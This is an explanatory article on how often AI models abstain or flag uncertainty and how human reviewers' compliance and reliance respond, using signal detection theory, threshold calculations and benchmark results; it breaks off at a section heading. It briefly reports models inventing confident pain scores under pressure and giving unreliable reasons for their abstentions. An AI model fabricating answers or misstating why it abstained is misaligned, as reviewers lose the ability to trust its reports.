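# How Often an AI Model Abstains and Whether Human Reviewers Keep Trusting It

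## Abstentions, uncertainty flags and the reviewers who read them

When an AI system answers a question, reads a scan or drafts a document, a person in many workplaces must accept, correct or replace the result before anyone acts on it. Developers can help this reviewer by having the system abstain when it is likely to be wrong, or answer but flag the answer as uncertain. In both designs, the system computes an uncertainty score and abstains or adds a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold. The threshold determines how often the reviewer sees an abstention or a flag, and it may also affect how the reviewer treats all the other answers.

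A reviewer might have 1,000 answers from a language model to check, of which the model has flagged 560 as doubtful. Of the flagged answers, 320 are wrong and 240 are correct, so the time spent checking those 240 is wasted. Another 80 wrong answers are among the 440 that the model didn't flag. After thirty or forty needless checks, the reviewer may start dismissing flags without checking the answers, and errors that the model correctly flagged will reach the client. Or the reviewer may check every flagged answer carefully but assume the rest are correct, and miss the 80 errors among them. A lower threshold for flagging would leave fewer errors unflagged but add more needless flags.

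### Withholding an answer and marking it

A model that abstains withholds its answer and leaves the case to the reviewer. An uncertainty flag accompanies an answer and marks all or part of it as doubtful. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) distinguish the abstention policy, the rule that determines when the model abstains, from the abstention regime that users experience. The regime includes the sequence of answers and abstentions users see and anything they have been told about the policy. Users can therefore behave differently with two systems that have the same policy.

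Published work draws the line between abstaining and flagging uncertainty in different places. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer but also counts expressed uncertainty as a form of it. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, scores "I am not sure" as an abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots, counts a hedged guess such as "Most likely red" as an answer. A reply such as "I am not sure, but most likely red" could be scored either way, so abstention rates from different benchmarks may not be directly comparable.

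For a reviewer, an abstention differs from an uncertainty flag mainly because it leaves no answer to accept. People do accept uncertain answers. In the fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants used about 63% of the AI's high-certainty predictions and still used about 47% of its low-certainty ones.

When a model abstains, the reviewer has no answer to accept. A reviewer who thinks the model abstains too readily can therefore act on that opinion only by handling the deferred case carelessly, pressing the model to answer anyway, or giving up the tool.

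Good evidence shows that people handle deferred cases differently from ordinary ones. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians who read that a model had deferred to them missed more needed treatments than clinicians working without AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment with wildlife conservation data, showed that how a system communicates its deferral changes how accurately people judge the case.

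The mix of cases a model defers can also affect reviewers' accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied learning to defer, in which a model is trained to hand its harder cases to a human. The designer sets the coverage, meaning the share of cases the model keeps, so 90% coverage sends a tenth of the cases to the reviewer. On a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images, three such methods at 90% coverage deferred a disproportionate share of that class, between 38% and 48%. The team then asked 226 people to sort galaxy images that a model had deferred. Participants whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class than participants with a balanced mix, perhaps because a long run of identical answers made them second-guess themselves.

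These results do not show carelessness or measure distrust, but a distrustful reviewer who rushed the deferred cases would produce much the same results. Error rates on those cases alone are therefore not enough to determine what a reviewer thinks of the model.

Pressing the model for an answer is easier to observe. In a workplace survey, *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), rephrasing the question was the most common response when the AI gave no good answer, ahead of turning to a person or another channel. Chat logs in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) include a student who asked ChatGPT to answer a job-interview question and was told that an AI has no personal qualifications. The student reworded the request as one for advice and received a usable outline. Rewording did no harm there, but it is riskier when the model had good reason to abstain. *Refusal Is Not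 Robustness* (2026) tested models on speech transcripts that held no information about a patient's pain. Under cooperative prompts, six of the models abstained between 97% and 100% of the time. Under pressure, several models' abstention rates varied widely with the exact wording of the demand, and two models invented a confident pain score under all three wordings. A reviewer who presses a model this way can end up with an answer that doesn't show the model first abstained.

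Other users leave. One student in the same ChatGPT logs asked for a comparison of two colouring-book pages, learned that the model could not see the images, typed a one-word insult and ended the conversation. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of AI responses. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale. False answers scored higher, although the same people rated them as less accurate than true ones. Low ratings in a paid survey are weaker evidence than users closing their accounts.

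Abstentions can also affect how reviewers treat the advice a model gives later, and the effect isn't always negative. In a study by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as financial experts accepted more of the advice that followed some abstentions than similar participants who had received advice every time. Participants who didn't rate themselves as experts tended to accept less.

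### Counting the four outcomes

Signal detection theory, which describes mathematically how well a detector picks out a signal from background noise, provides terms for counting flagging errors. In AI review, the signal is a wrong answer by the model, so a "hit" is a wrong answer that the model flagged. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, illustrates the scheme with 100 cases of an automated alarm. If these cases are read as AI answers, the counts are one-tenth of those for the reviewer's 1,000 answers.

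| | Model's answer wrong | Model's answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Not flagged | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A miss is a wrong answer that the model did not flag. A false alarm is a right answer that it flagged, and a correct rejection is a right answer that it did not flag. Six rates can be calculated from the counts.

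| Rate | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all answers that are wrong | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Flag rate | Share of all answers that carry a flag | 56/100 = 0.56 |
| Hit rate | Share of wrong answers that carry a flag | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | Share of right answers that carry a flag | 24/60 = 0.40 |
| Precision of flags, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 32/56 = 0.57 |
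| Reliability of silence, or negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged answers that are right | 36/44 = 0.82 |

The hit rate and the false alarm rate come from the columns of the first table, and only someone who already knows which answers are wrong can compute them. A developer can do this with a labelled test set, but a reviewer sees only whether an answer is flagged. The measures that apply to the reviewer therefore come from the rows. They are the precision of flags and the reliability of silence.

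Bayes' theorem connects the two views through the base rate. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the numbers above, precision is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24), or 0.57. Now suppose a better model gets only 5% of its answers wrong, while the hit rate and false alarm rate of its flags stay the same. Precision drops to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.38), a little under 0.10, so about nine flags in ten are needless. The reliability of silence rises from 0.82 to 0.98. Schuler notes that real hazards are typically rare and that experimenters raise their frequency in the laboratory, so participants in alarm studies may well meet more precise alarms than the same detector would give in real use.

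It is harder to tell whether an abstention was a hit, meaning that it prevented a wrong answer, because nobody has seen the answer the model would have given. Researchers can sometimes recover that answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had abstained by choosing "Unknown" and reran them without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. By that count, only about a third of the abstentions were hits.

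### Compliance and reliance

The table describes the model, and alarm research has terms for what the reviewer does with its flags. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a categorisation task modelled on a production plant, with a warning indicator to help them, and saw signs that trust in the warnings had two dimensions. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, based a wider analysis on these dimensions, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is taking no precaution when there is no warning. Someone reviewing AI answers shows compliance by checking those the model has flagged and reliance by passing the rest.

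In principle each depends on one row of the table. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, put it as a norm: compliance should follow the precision of the alarms and ignore the reliability of silence, and reliance should do the reverse. (Actual people are less tidy, and in that experiment imprecise alarms weakened reliance as well.)

A single score for "trust" combines compliance with flags and reliance on their absence. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each review the 100 answers in the table, and that a check always exposes a wrong answer. Ana checks the flagged answers and accepts the rest, so she makes 56 checks and passes 8 wrong answers. Ben accepts everything without checking and passes 40 wrong answers. Carla checks all 100 and passes none, but she gets no use from the flags. Ben and Carla might both say they trust the system "not much",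 Ben because so many flags turned out to be needless and Carla because she once found a bad error in an unflagged answer. Ben complies too little with the flags, and fewer false alarms would help him. Carla does not rely on the absence of a flag at all, though fewer misses might change her mind. Unless the doubt score improves, moving the threshold to suit one of them makes things worse for the other.

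Overall ratings of a system can hide how people react to its abstentions. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study strongly disliked individual refusals, but their overall ratings, which included trust, competence and usefulness, did not differ significantly between systems that refused often, seldom or never.

Reliance in Meyer's sense, leaving unflagged answers alone, is a sensible use of time if 98 in 100 of those answers are correct and little is at stake. Over-reliance, by contrast, means accepting output that a reasonable check would have shown to be wrong, and it can happen even when the output is flagged. Research on AI advice blurs this distinction, because there "reliance" usually means accepting the model's answer, with or without a flag. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports the common standard that reliance is appropriate when people accept correct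 recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The fact-checking study accordingly gives an over-reliance rate of 36%, the share of incorrect predictions that participants used. That figure doesn't show how many of those predictions, if any, came with low certainty, in which case using them was a failure of compliance, and how many looked certain.

### Where the comparison with alarms is weak

Participants in alarm experiments often find out immediately whether the alarm was right. Wiczorek and colleagues, for example, gave feedback after every trial. Reviewers at work may never find out, so Wolczynski and colleagues gave their participants no feedback. They cite evidence that physicians often do not hear how their diagnoses turned out. Without feedback, a reviewer can discover a false alarm only by checking a flagged answer, and a miss only by checking an unflagged one. A reviewer who trusts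 unflagged answers without checking them will therefore get a good sense of how often flagged answers are wrong, but almost no sense of how often unflagged answers are right.

Reviewers can also lose patience with a system without catching it in an error. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the advice was always sound, but self-rated experts who received it on every case accepted less of it as the session went on. The decline was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest it came from the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. The cry-wolf effect, in which people comply less after many false alarms, does not readily explain it.

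Unlike a smoke detector, which is separate from the fire, a model's doubt score usually comes from the model whose answer is in question, so a single defect can cause both an error and the failure to flag it. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring doubt passage by passage, documents this problem in consistency-based scores, which measure disagreement among several sampled answers. These scores show the least doubt when the model repeats the same false claim every time. Readers who see only some passages highlighted may also assume that somebody has checked the rest. The reasons a model gives for abstaining can also be unreliable. In the experiment with the "Unknown" option, models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to the question being unanswerable, though they could get about two thirds of those questions right. Users sometimes notice such mismatches, as participants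 did in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) when stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers.

An alarm is also most useful when the person responding can check whether it is right, by reading a gauge or opening a bag. A reviewer of AI output may be less able than the model, and may be weakest on the flagged cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier experiment in which information about the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence. In the table, 24 of the 56 flagged answers (43%) are right, so a reviewer who replaces all of them improves the result only by being right more than 43% of the time on those cases. With the better model, which errs on 5% of cases, about 90% of flagged answers are right, and the reviewer would have to exceed that rate.

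## What signal detection theory predicts when the threshold moves

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also adds needless flags. The size of both effects depends on how much the doubt scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Signal detection theory starts from a simple model of that overlap.

### Two overlapping curves

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the example of a glaucoma test that measures pressure in the eye. Diseased eyes tend to have higher pressure than healthy ones, but in their illustration readings between 10 and 40 units can come from either. A clinic that calls every reading of 30 or more "diseased" will therefore miss some glaucoma and alarm some healthy patients. If it lowers the cutoff, it will catch more glaucoma but also alarm more healthy patients.

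In AI review, the doubt score takes the place of eye pressure. The standard model assumes that the scores of right answers form a bell curve, and that the scores of wrong answers form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. When d′ is 0 the curves coincide and flags carry no information, while a d′ of 5 means almost perfect separation. The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and the model flags every answer that scores above it. (The same arithmetic applies to a model that abstains above the line.)

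In this example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and d′ is 1.5. Scores are centred on 0 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. With the threshold at 0.5, about 31% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones score above it, so the model flags 278 right answers and 84 wrong ones. The table shows results for this threshold and two higher ones, with counts rounded to whole answers.

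| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | All flags | Wrong answers not flagged | Precision of flags (PPV) | Reliability of silence (NPV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 278 | 362 | 16 | 0.23 | 0.975 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 60 | 110 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.944 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 6 | 21 | 84 | 0.74 | 0.914 |

From the lowest threshold to the highest, precision triples and the number of flags falls by 94%. The number of wrong answers that go unflagged rises from 16 to 84, but NPV, the share of unflagged answers that are right, drops by only six percentage points. NPV is misleading when errors are fairly rare. Even with no flags at all, 90% of these answers would be right, so at a threshold of 2.5 the reviewer learns almost nothing new from the absence of a flag.

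The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. All three rows of the table lie on one such curve. The area under it measures the detector's accuracy independently of the threshold. Swets and colleagues interpret this area as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. For a d′ of 1.5, it is about 0.86. Moving the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve. To get more precise flags without missing more errors, a developer has to improve the score itself. If d′ rose to 2.5, a threshold of 2.5 would still catch 50 errors, but it would flag only 6 right answers, and precision would be 0.90.

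### Better models and less precise flags

Precision can fall sharply when a model becomes more accurate. If a new version gets only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, while its d′ and threshold both stay at 1.5, it flags 5 of the 10 errors and 66 of the 990 right answers. Precision falls from 0.45 to 0.07, and a reviewer may reasonably conclude that the flags have got worse.

The developer could restore a precision of 0.45 by raising the threshold to about 3.4, but the model would then flag only 3% of its errors. Keeping both the old precision and the old hit rate would require a d′ of about 2.5. A more accurate model therefore needs a better doubt score to keep its flags as useful to the reviewer.

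Other detectors show the same effect. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that warnings often have a low PPV even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Swets and colleagues cite a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, or a d′ of about 3.3. Because so few bags hold explosives, one estimate was that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every real find in normal use. In computer security, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, report a measurement from one large operation, where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack.

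People can lower the base rate too. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* describes systems in which the operator's actions help determine how often dangerous events occur. A skilled operator prevents more of them, so a larger share of the remaining warnings are false. Something similar would happen to a reviewer who learned to write clearer questions and so got fewer wrong answers.

### The best threshold when the reviewer always acts on flags

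The simplest reviewer to plan for checks every flagged answer and accepts the rest. For this reviewer, each outcome has a fixed loss, and the best threshold balances the loss from a false flag, *F*, against the loss from a missed error, *M*.

Consider an answer with doubt score *x*. At that score, let *w* be the height of the curve for wrong answers and *r* the height of the curve for right ones, and let *b* again be the base rate. Flagging the answer is worthwhile if the expected loss from leaving it unflagged is larger than the expected loss from a needless check:

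*b* × *w* × *M* > (1 − *b*) × *r* × *F*.

Rearranging gives a rule about *w*/*r*, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a score like this one comes from wrong answers than from right ones. The model should flag when the ratio exceeds

β = ((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*F*/*M*).

For two bell curves of equal width, with right answers centred on 0, the likelihood ratio at *x* is exp(d′*x* − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the position of the threshold:

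*x* = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

Swets and colleagues credit the cost rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals. In the full version, *F* and *M* are differences between outcomes. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and an error that reaches the client loses 100. Catching the error saves 100 minutes but uses 10, so a miss loses a net 90 minutes, nine times as much as a false flag.

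With that ratio and 100 errors in 1,000 answers, β is 9 × 1/9 = 1. Its logarithm is 0, so the best threshold is 0.75, halfway between the two curves. There the model flags 281 answers and misses 23 errors. Of the flags, 204 are needless, so precision is 0.27. This threshold is still the best one for the reviewer, even with nearly three in four flags needless, because missing an error is much worse than making a needless check.

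Stated as a probability, the rule is that the model should flag any answer whose chance of being wrong exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), here one in ten. Swets and colleagues illustrate the same choice with mammography. A radiologist who acts at a 5% probability of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At 2%, the radiologist would find 95 and alarm 50.

In the example, setting the threshold slightly too high or too low adds little to the total penalty for errors. If a false flag counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the total is 900 with no flags and 408 at the best threshold. It is 421 at both 0.5 and 1.0, only 3% above the minimum. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 reduces the number of flags from 362 to 212, so a developer who suspects that reviewers will tire of flags can remove about 40% of them without increasing the penalty. The penalty grows quickly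 at higher thresholds, to 510 at 1.5 and 763 at 2.5.

The more accurate model needs a much higher threshold. With 10 errors in 1,000 answers and the same costs, β is 11 and the best threshold is about 2.35. The model then flags 11 answers, 2 of them wrong. The total cost is 82, compared with 90 with no flags, so flags help only slightly at this base rate and d′. If the developer left the threshold at 0.75, the total cost would be 245, much higher than with no flags.

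Thresholds do sometimes stay the same when a test is put to a new use. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers of early HIV tests chose cutoffs for screening donated blood and kept them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If errors were equally harmful everywhere, the best β would range from about 3,000 for the blood donors to near 1 for the clinic visitors.

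### The ideal reviewer's two cutoffs

Reviewers usually form their own impression of an answer before deciding whether to check it. A lawyer skimming a contract summary may notice that a date looks odd, whether or not the model has flagged it. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the usual account of how such a person should use an automated aid, Robinson and Sorkin's (1985) contingent criterion model. The aid gives its verdict first, and the person then judges the case against a personal cutoff, which should be lower after an alarm and higher after no alarm.

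Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, show how far each cutoff should move. The ideal reviewer applies the same cost rule as before, but replaces the base rate with the probability of an error now that the model has flagged the answer or left it alone. After a flag that probability is the PPV. After silence it is 1 − NPV. The two critical likelihood ratios are therefore

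β after a flag = (*F*/*M*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

β after silence = (*F*/*M*) × NPV/(1 − NPV).

Suppose a quick skim gives the reviewer a d′ of 1, and a miss is still nine times as bad as a false flag. On the reviewer's scale of suspicion, right answers are centred on 0 and wrong ones on 1. The best cutoff is 0.5 without the model's help, but with that help it depends on where the developer has put the threshold.

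| Model's threshold | PPV | Reviewer's best cutoff after a flag | NPV | Reviewer's best cutoff after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.975 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.968 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | −1.51 | 0.944 | 1.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.74 | −2.74 | 0.914 | 0.67 |

With the model's threshold at 0.75, this reviewer checks a flagged answer unless it looks clearly sound, and checks an unflagged one only if it looks quite suspicious. That means checking about 230 of the 281 flagged answers and 35 of the 719 unflagged ones. The reviewer misses about 21 errors, compared with 23 for someone who checks every flagged answer and no others, and makes 16 fewer checks. At a threshold of 2.5, the reviewer should check almost every flagged answer and be almost as watchful with unflagged ones as someone working without the model.

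Each formula contains only one of the two predictive values, so in Meyer's terms, ideal compliance with flags depends only on their precision (PPV), and ideal reliance on unflagged answers depends only on the reliability of those answers (NPV). Experimental support for this prediction is mixed.

Moving the threshold cannot test the prediction by itself, because it changes PPV and NPV in opposite directions. Compliance and reliance should then move in opposite directions too, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. A low threshold should leave people relaxed when the alarm is silent and sceptical when it sounds. To vary PPV while NPV stays the same, an experimenter must also change the detector's sensitivity or the base rate.

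People shift their cutoffs in the right direction but not as far as the ideal, a tendency psychologists call "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar also describe the opposite mistake, in which participants kept responding to a warning light that had no connection with the state of the system. Bartlett and McCarley caution that such shifts don't prove people are adjusting a cutoff, because someone who follows no cutoff rule and settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin will also say "signal" more often after an alarm. In their experiments, people judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The participants' accuracy came closest to that of the two least efficient of the seven strategies the researchers compared.

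### Machine and reviewer in series

When the reviewer also contributes a judgement, the threshold should optimise the combined performance of machine and person. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for settings such as aircraft flight decks and power plant control rooms. An automated monitor raises an alarm based on noisy data, and a human monitor then examines partly overlapping data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually chose the alarm threshold that gave the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best combined performance, and that the right one depends heavily on how the person monitors and how much other work they have.

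For an ideal reviewer the difference can be small. In the running example there is none, because a β of 1 makes the problem symmetrical and 0.75 is the best threshold for both the model alone and the pair. If a miss were only three times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold would be about 1.5 for the model alone and about 1.2 for the pair, since the reviewer can dismiss some of the extra false flags after a skim. But using the lower threshold would reduce the pair's total loss by little more than 1%.

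Workload makes a much larger difference. Suppose the reviewer has time for only 150 checks and sees the flags but not the scores behind them. At a threshold of 0.75, the best setting for the model judged alone, the model flags 281 answers. A reviewer who picks 150 of them at random will find about 41 errors. If the developer raises the threshold to about 1.28, the model flags only 150 answers, and checking all of them uncovers 59 errors. The reviewer catches 18 more errors with the same number of checks, even though this threshold is worse for the model judged alone.

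In these two examples, the best threshold is lower than the machine's own optimum when the reviewer is skilled and has time to spare, and higher when the reviewer is overloaded. Wickens and Colcombe read Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person and machine together may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare. That fits the overloaded reviewer better than the skilled one with time to spare.

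Meyer and Kuchar put an upper limit on what the pairing can achieve. If the aid has sensitivity d′A and the human d′H, the best combined sensitivity is approximately

√(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A).

Two detectors with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. When the aid's d′ is 2 and the human's is 1, the pair reaches only about 2.06, and a person who gives the aid too little weight can easily bring the pair's d′ below the aid's own. For the reviewer and model in the running example, the formula gives 1.67, close to the 1.64 calculated directly from the cutoffs, compared with 1.5 for the model alone. The gain is modest because a flag reduces a continuous score to a yes or a no, so the reviewer never learns whether an answer barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

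### Assumptions that may fail

Consistency-based scores miss errors that a model repeats in every sample, so these errors don't fit the second bell curve. Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong answers in the example are repeated errors whose scores follow the curve for right answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the model then misses 32 errors instead of 16, and lowering the threshold further catches the repeated errors only at the same rate as it flags right answers. A separate problem arises if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of right answers. A very low doubt score can then be a sign of error, so no single threshold is best.

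The formula also needs a number for how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other, which few organisations will state. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many safe people should be hospitalised as dangerous to prevent the release of one who turns out to be violent. They argue that any threshold implies such a judgment, so it may be better to make it explicit. In the running example, a developer who chooses a threshold of 0.5 is treating a missed error as about 13 times as bad as a false flag. At 1.5 the ratio is about 3. At 2.5 it is below 1, so the developer is treating a needless check as worse than an undetected error, which few would defend if asked. Meyer and Kuchar assume that operator and system share the same payoffs, but these may differ. A reviewer paid by the number of documents finished loses pay with every check and may lose nothing when an error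 gets through.

The signal detection model also assumes that the AI model and the reviewer make mistakes independently. Among wrong answers, and separately among right ones, the reviewer's suspicion should be unrelated to the AI model's doubt score. That seems optimistic for AI output, where the same fluent, plausible sentence may both get a low doubt score and read well to the reviewer. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and ElRif (1997) had people monitor a system alongside an alarm and varied how much of the alarm's information they shared. The more the information overlapped, the worse the person and alarm together distinguished normal states from abnormal ones. Meyer and Kuchar therefore think their own estimates of the benefit are probably too high. The signal detection model also treats each case as separate, but errors may occur together,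 as when one misread clause makes every answer about a contract wrong.

Finally, the threshold formula assumes that the reviewer checks every flag, even though 73% of flags are needless at the best setting in the example. If needless flags lead the reviewer to skip some checks, the 77 errors that the model flagged will no longer all be caught, and the optimum will move. Wickens and Colcombe note that alarm designers have tended to set thresholds low because they consider misses worse than false alarms. Buyers have encouraged this. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and no limit on false alarms. Meanwhile, officials were asking whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The two-curve model can be used to find the threshold that would produce that proportion, but it doesn't predict how pilots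 would react to the false alarms.

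## Benchmark tests of how often models abstain and how precisely

In the running example, the model had a doubt score with a d′ of 1.5, and the developer could set the abstention threshold anywhere. Real doubt scores come from several sources. Published benchmarks measure models' failures to abstain much more often than they measure how many abstentions were needed.

### Where the doubt score comes from

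A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The doubt score that takes the least computation uses these probabilities directly and rises when the model picks tokens to which it gave low probabilities. *SpanUQ* shows the weakness of this method with a sentence saying that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. Only the year is wrong (it was 1903). But "physicist" gets a moderate doubt score only because other words could easily have followed, and even "was" and "a" get scores, though neither is a factual claim.

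A second method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they agree. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Sampling takes 10 to 20 times as much compute as a single answer, and it usually produces one score for the whole answer. The Curie sentence scores 0.52, so a reviewer can see that something may be wrong but not where.

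Developers can also train a probe, a small network that estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activations. The *SpanUQ* probe adds less than 3% to the running time and scores each span of text separately. It gives "Polish physicist" 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the year.

Finally, a model can express doubt in words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely" correspond to stable levels of confidence. They measured confidence by the agreement between a model's samples. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they averaged each model's confidence over the sentences in which it used a given phrase. The averages carried over poorly from one dataset to another. GPT-5's confidence in a sentence differed from the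 phrase's average by 0.11 on a 0-to-1 scale when both came from the same dataset, and by 0.26 when they came from different ones.

The phrases were also close in meaning. Most models seemed to rank them consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one large model, Qwen3-32B. A reviewer can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but probably not much from whether the model wrote "perhaps" or "probably". How uncertain a model must be before it hedges also varies by task.

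### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Researchers describe each threshold by its coverage and its risk. Coverage is one minus the flag rate. Risk is the share of unflagged answers that are wrong, or one minus the reliability of silence. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. Selective prediction goes back to C. K. Chow, who showed in 1957 and 1970 that a character-reading machine performs best when it rejects any character whose most probable reading has a probability below a cutoff, which depends on how harmful errors are relative to rejections.

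In the running example, with 100 errors in 1,000 answers, risk is 10% at full coverage, 5.6% at 89% coverage and 2.5% at 64%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares such risk-coverage curves with that of an oracle, an imaginary model that withholds its wrong answers first. In the example, the oracle would reach zero risk at 90% coverage, where the actual model's risk is about 5.8%.

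Better calibration does not necessarily close that gap. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and got 90% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone decide which answers to flag. Rabanser splits the gap into five sources of error and shows why calibration alone cannot fix scores that rank answers in the wrong order.

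The precision of flags can be worked out from the curve. If *b* is the risk at full coverage and *r* the risk at coverage *c*, then

PPV = (*b* − *rc*) / (1 − *c*).

At 89% coverage this gives (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.11, or 0.45, as before. Calculating *b* requires the model's answer to every question, including those it would withhold, so *b* is unavailable when the model itself decides to abstain.

### How often current models guess

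*AA-Omniscience*, from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The company publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

Current models differ greatly on this measure. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, which means the model guessed more often than not when it lacked the right answer. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which nearly always abstained when it lacked the right answer.

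The hallucination rate resembles a miss rate, the share of would-be errors that reach the reviewer without a warning. The two differ because models sometimes abstain on questions they would have got right. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, gets 500 right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 300. Its hallucination rate is 40%, or 200 of the 500 questions it didn't answer correctly. Its miss rate and precision also depend on how many of the 300 it would have got right.

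| If the model had answered the other 300 | Hallucination rate | Miss rate | Precision of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have got 90 right | 40% | 200/410 = 49% | 210/300 = 0.70 |
| It would have got 240 right | 40% | 200/260 = 77% | 60/300 = 0.20 |

In the second case, the model could have answered four out of five of the questions it passes to the reviewer by abstaining. The hallucination rate also understates the miss rate, because needless abstentions increase its denominator.

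A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining often. On one snapshot of the leaderboard, from before the release of GPT-6.2, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate (1%). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 67% of all questions correctly. It scored 43 on the main index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so about 24% of its responses were wrong and at most 9% were abstentions. When it did answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its abstentions therefore gave very few warnings, although the questions are difficult and a reviewer with easier work would see a smaller share of wrong answers.

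### Scoring that rewards guessing

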